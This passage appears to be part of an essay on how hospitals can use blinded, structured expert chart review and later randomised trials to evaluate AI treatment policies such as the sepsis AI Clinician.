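Reviewers should see the notes and scans as well as the policy's variables, because notes can reveal flaws in a policy, as two patients' notes did with the rebuilt AI Clinician. However, none of these studies compared verdicts based on full records with verdicts based on partial ones.

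Reviewers should next write down what they would have done, before seeing either choice, because doctors' doses in the prescribing experiments shifted when they saw a suggestion. This keeps reviewers' first answers on record even if they later change them, as the physicians in Festor and colleagues' study did in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's dose. Reviewers should see figures on how often other doctors choose each treatment only after that, because *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* found that seeing their peers' actions led many clinicians to second-guess their first choice.

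In a blinded review, the reviewer judges a treatment without knowing whether it came from the policy or the doctor. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) used this design to evaluate models trained to imitate clinicians. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 visits by older patients. For each visit, they saw a list of diagnoses and orders (such as tests and referrals) from either one of two models or the clinician who had seen the patient. They marked anything they disagreed with and anything missing.

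Reviewers raised equivalent numbers of objections to the models' diagnoses and the real clinicians' diagnoses, with equivalence defined as a difference of less than one objection per visit. For orders, the results did not establish equivalence. The objections to the clinicians' decisions gave the researchers a baseline. If reviewers reject 20% of a policy's treatments and also 20% of the doctors', the rejections don't show that the policy is worse.

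Showing one treatment per chart also lets researchers mix in cases where the policy and the doctor agree. If every chart came with two different treatments, reviewers would know that one was the computer's. With a single treatment, the agreeing cases look like all the others. A second reviewer can judge the alternative on the same chart, which doubles the reading for each disagreement. Mixing in agreeing cases should also stop reviewers from assuming that every chart contains a mistake, though none of these studies tests that.

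Hiding the source can fail if the policy's doses look strange. One of the AI Clinician's fluid levels was 75 mL over four hours, which a clinician in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Rounding doses to amounts doctors normally order would help, as long as this doesn't remove the disagreement. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is the protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test" of advice for patients with sepsis and severe lung failure. According to the registration published by Tundra Space, participants will rate how safe and appropriate each recommendation is, then guess whether it came from a clinician or the AI. A hospital could ask its reviewers to make the same guess to check whether they were blinded.

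The direct evidence for hiding the source is weaker than the evidence for hiding the outcome. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which experts were more confident when advice was labelled as coming from an AI, but no more or less accurate. Still, hiding the source takes little effort, and it protects against bias from reviewers who distrust computers as well as those who trust them too much.

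At least two people should read each chart and write their verdicts before discussing them. Streiffer and colleagues point to research in which groups of clinicians often did better than their individual members. When two reviewers disagree, the hospital should keep both verdicts, because the disagreement may mean that both treatments are defensible.

Finally, reviewers need to be able to answer "cannot tell". Eleven of the 24 clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* said they would want to examine the patient further, for example by raising the legs to see whether fluids were likely to help. A past chart may not contain that information. Suppose charts can settle 40 of 100 disagreements, 30 in favour of the doctor and 10 in favour of the policy. If reviewers have to guess about the other 60 and split them evenly, the total becomes 60 to 40, which makes the policy look much closer to the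 doctors than 30 to 10 does. None of these studies tests the effect of allowing "cannot tell", so the recommendation rests only on common sense so far.

### Do experts merely defend custom?

A policy that found a better treatment would look wrong to anyone who judged it by current practice. Eight of the clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* expected the AI to follow treatment guidelines. One rejected a recommendation because "We never jump straight to vasopressors", although the study notes some evidence that giving them early could help. The specialist panel in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, since a treatment that all five specialists underrated would have counted as a poor choice.

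Experts' general opinions may also conflict with their own predictions. In *Appropriateness of Care*, eight physicians rated the appropriateness of 45 reasons for performing endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery. They also estimated the chance of events such as a stroke with and without the operation, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate when it was worthwhile. The calculated answers correlated positively and significantly with the direct ratings for only two of the eight physicians. An expert who calls a treatment appropriate may therefore not be predicting that the patient will do better with it.

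The wording of the question can make this worse. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* asked participants whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. That question suits a lawsuit, but it is mainly about custom. A policy reviewer should ask what is likely to happen to the patient under each treatment, and why.

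A reviewer's reasons are useful because the hospital can check many of them. If a reviewer says a patient would have responded to fluids, analysts can look at how often blood pressure rose within a few hours in similar patients who received them. If the reviewer objects that guidelines advise against the policy's choice, analysts can check whether the trials behind the guideline included patients like this one. If the reviewer says the model has missed recent surgery, they can search the notes to count how many other patients in the same state had just had an operation. Ji and colleagues tested their suspicions this way across the whole dataset.

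A hospital can also agree on some hazards before reviewers look at any cases. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety check on the AI Clinician. Applying the same definitions to the policy and the doctors makes it harder for reviewers to judge them by different standards. The definitions still come from expert opinion, so they could be wrong too.

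Checks like these work best for facts about the patient and for effects that appear within hours. They are much weaker for claims that a treatment saves lives months later, because doctors' reasons for choosing the treatment distort the comparison between patients in the records who received it and those who didn't.

### What a reading cannot establish

By reading a case carefully, a reviewer can show that the policy relied on a false blood pressure reading or ignored an allergy, but not that patients would live longer under the policy, even if every expert agrees that its treatment was better. The hardest verdict to confirm is therefore often that existing practice was wrong, especially when few patients have received the alternative. Festor and colleagues mention an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

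Researchers can stop one step short of a trial by running the policy on current patients without acting on its advice. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* (2022) is a protocol for a study outside the laboratory. Running a policy this way would let reviewers ask the doctor for reasons the same day, when they might otherwise have to guess them from old notes. It wouldn't show how the policy's recommended treatment affects patients.

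Finding out which is right requires a randomised trial, which could be very large. Suppose that 15% of patients die under usual care and 13% would die under the policy. A trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the policy changed treatment for only one patient in five, and lowered only those patients' risk from 15% to 13%, the overall death rate would fall to 14.6%. Detecting that would take more than 120,000 patients in each group.

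Randomising only the patients for whom the policy and the doctor disagree would be far more efficient, and the chart review can help decide which of them to include. Doctors can't ethically assign patients to a treatment they believe is harmful, but they can randomise patients when informed reviewers think either choice is defensible. The trial would also have to specify whether doctors must follow the policy or may adapt its advice, as many physicians did in Sivaraman and colleagues' study. If they may adapt it, the trial measures how well the doctors and the policy do together, and the policy could do much worse alone.
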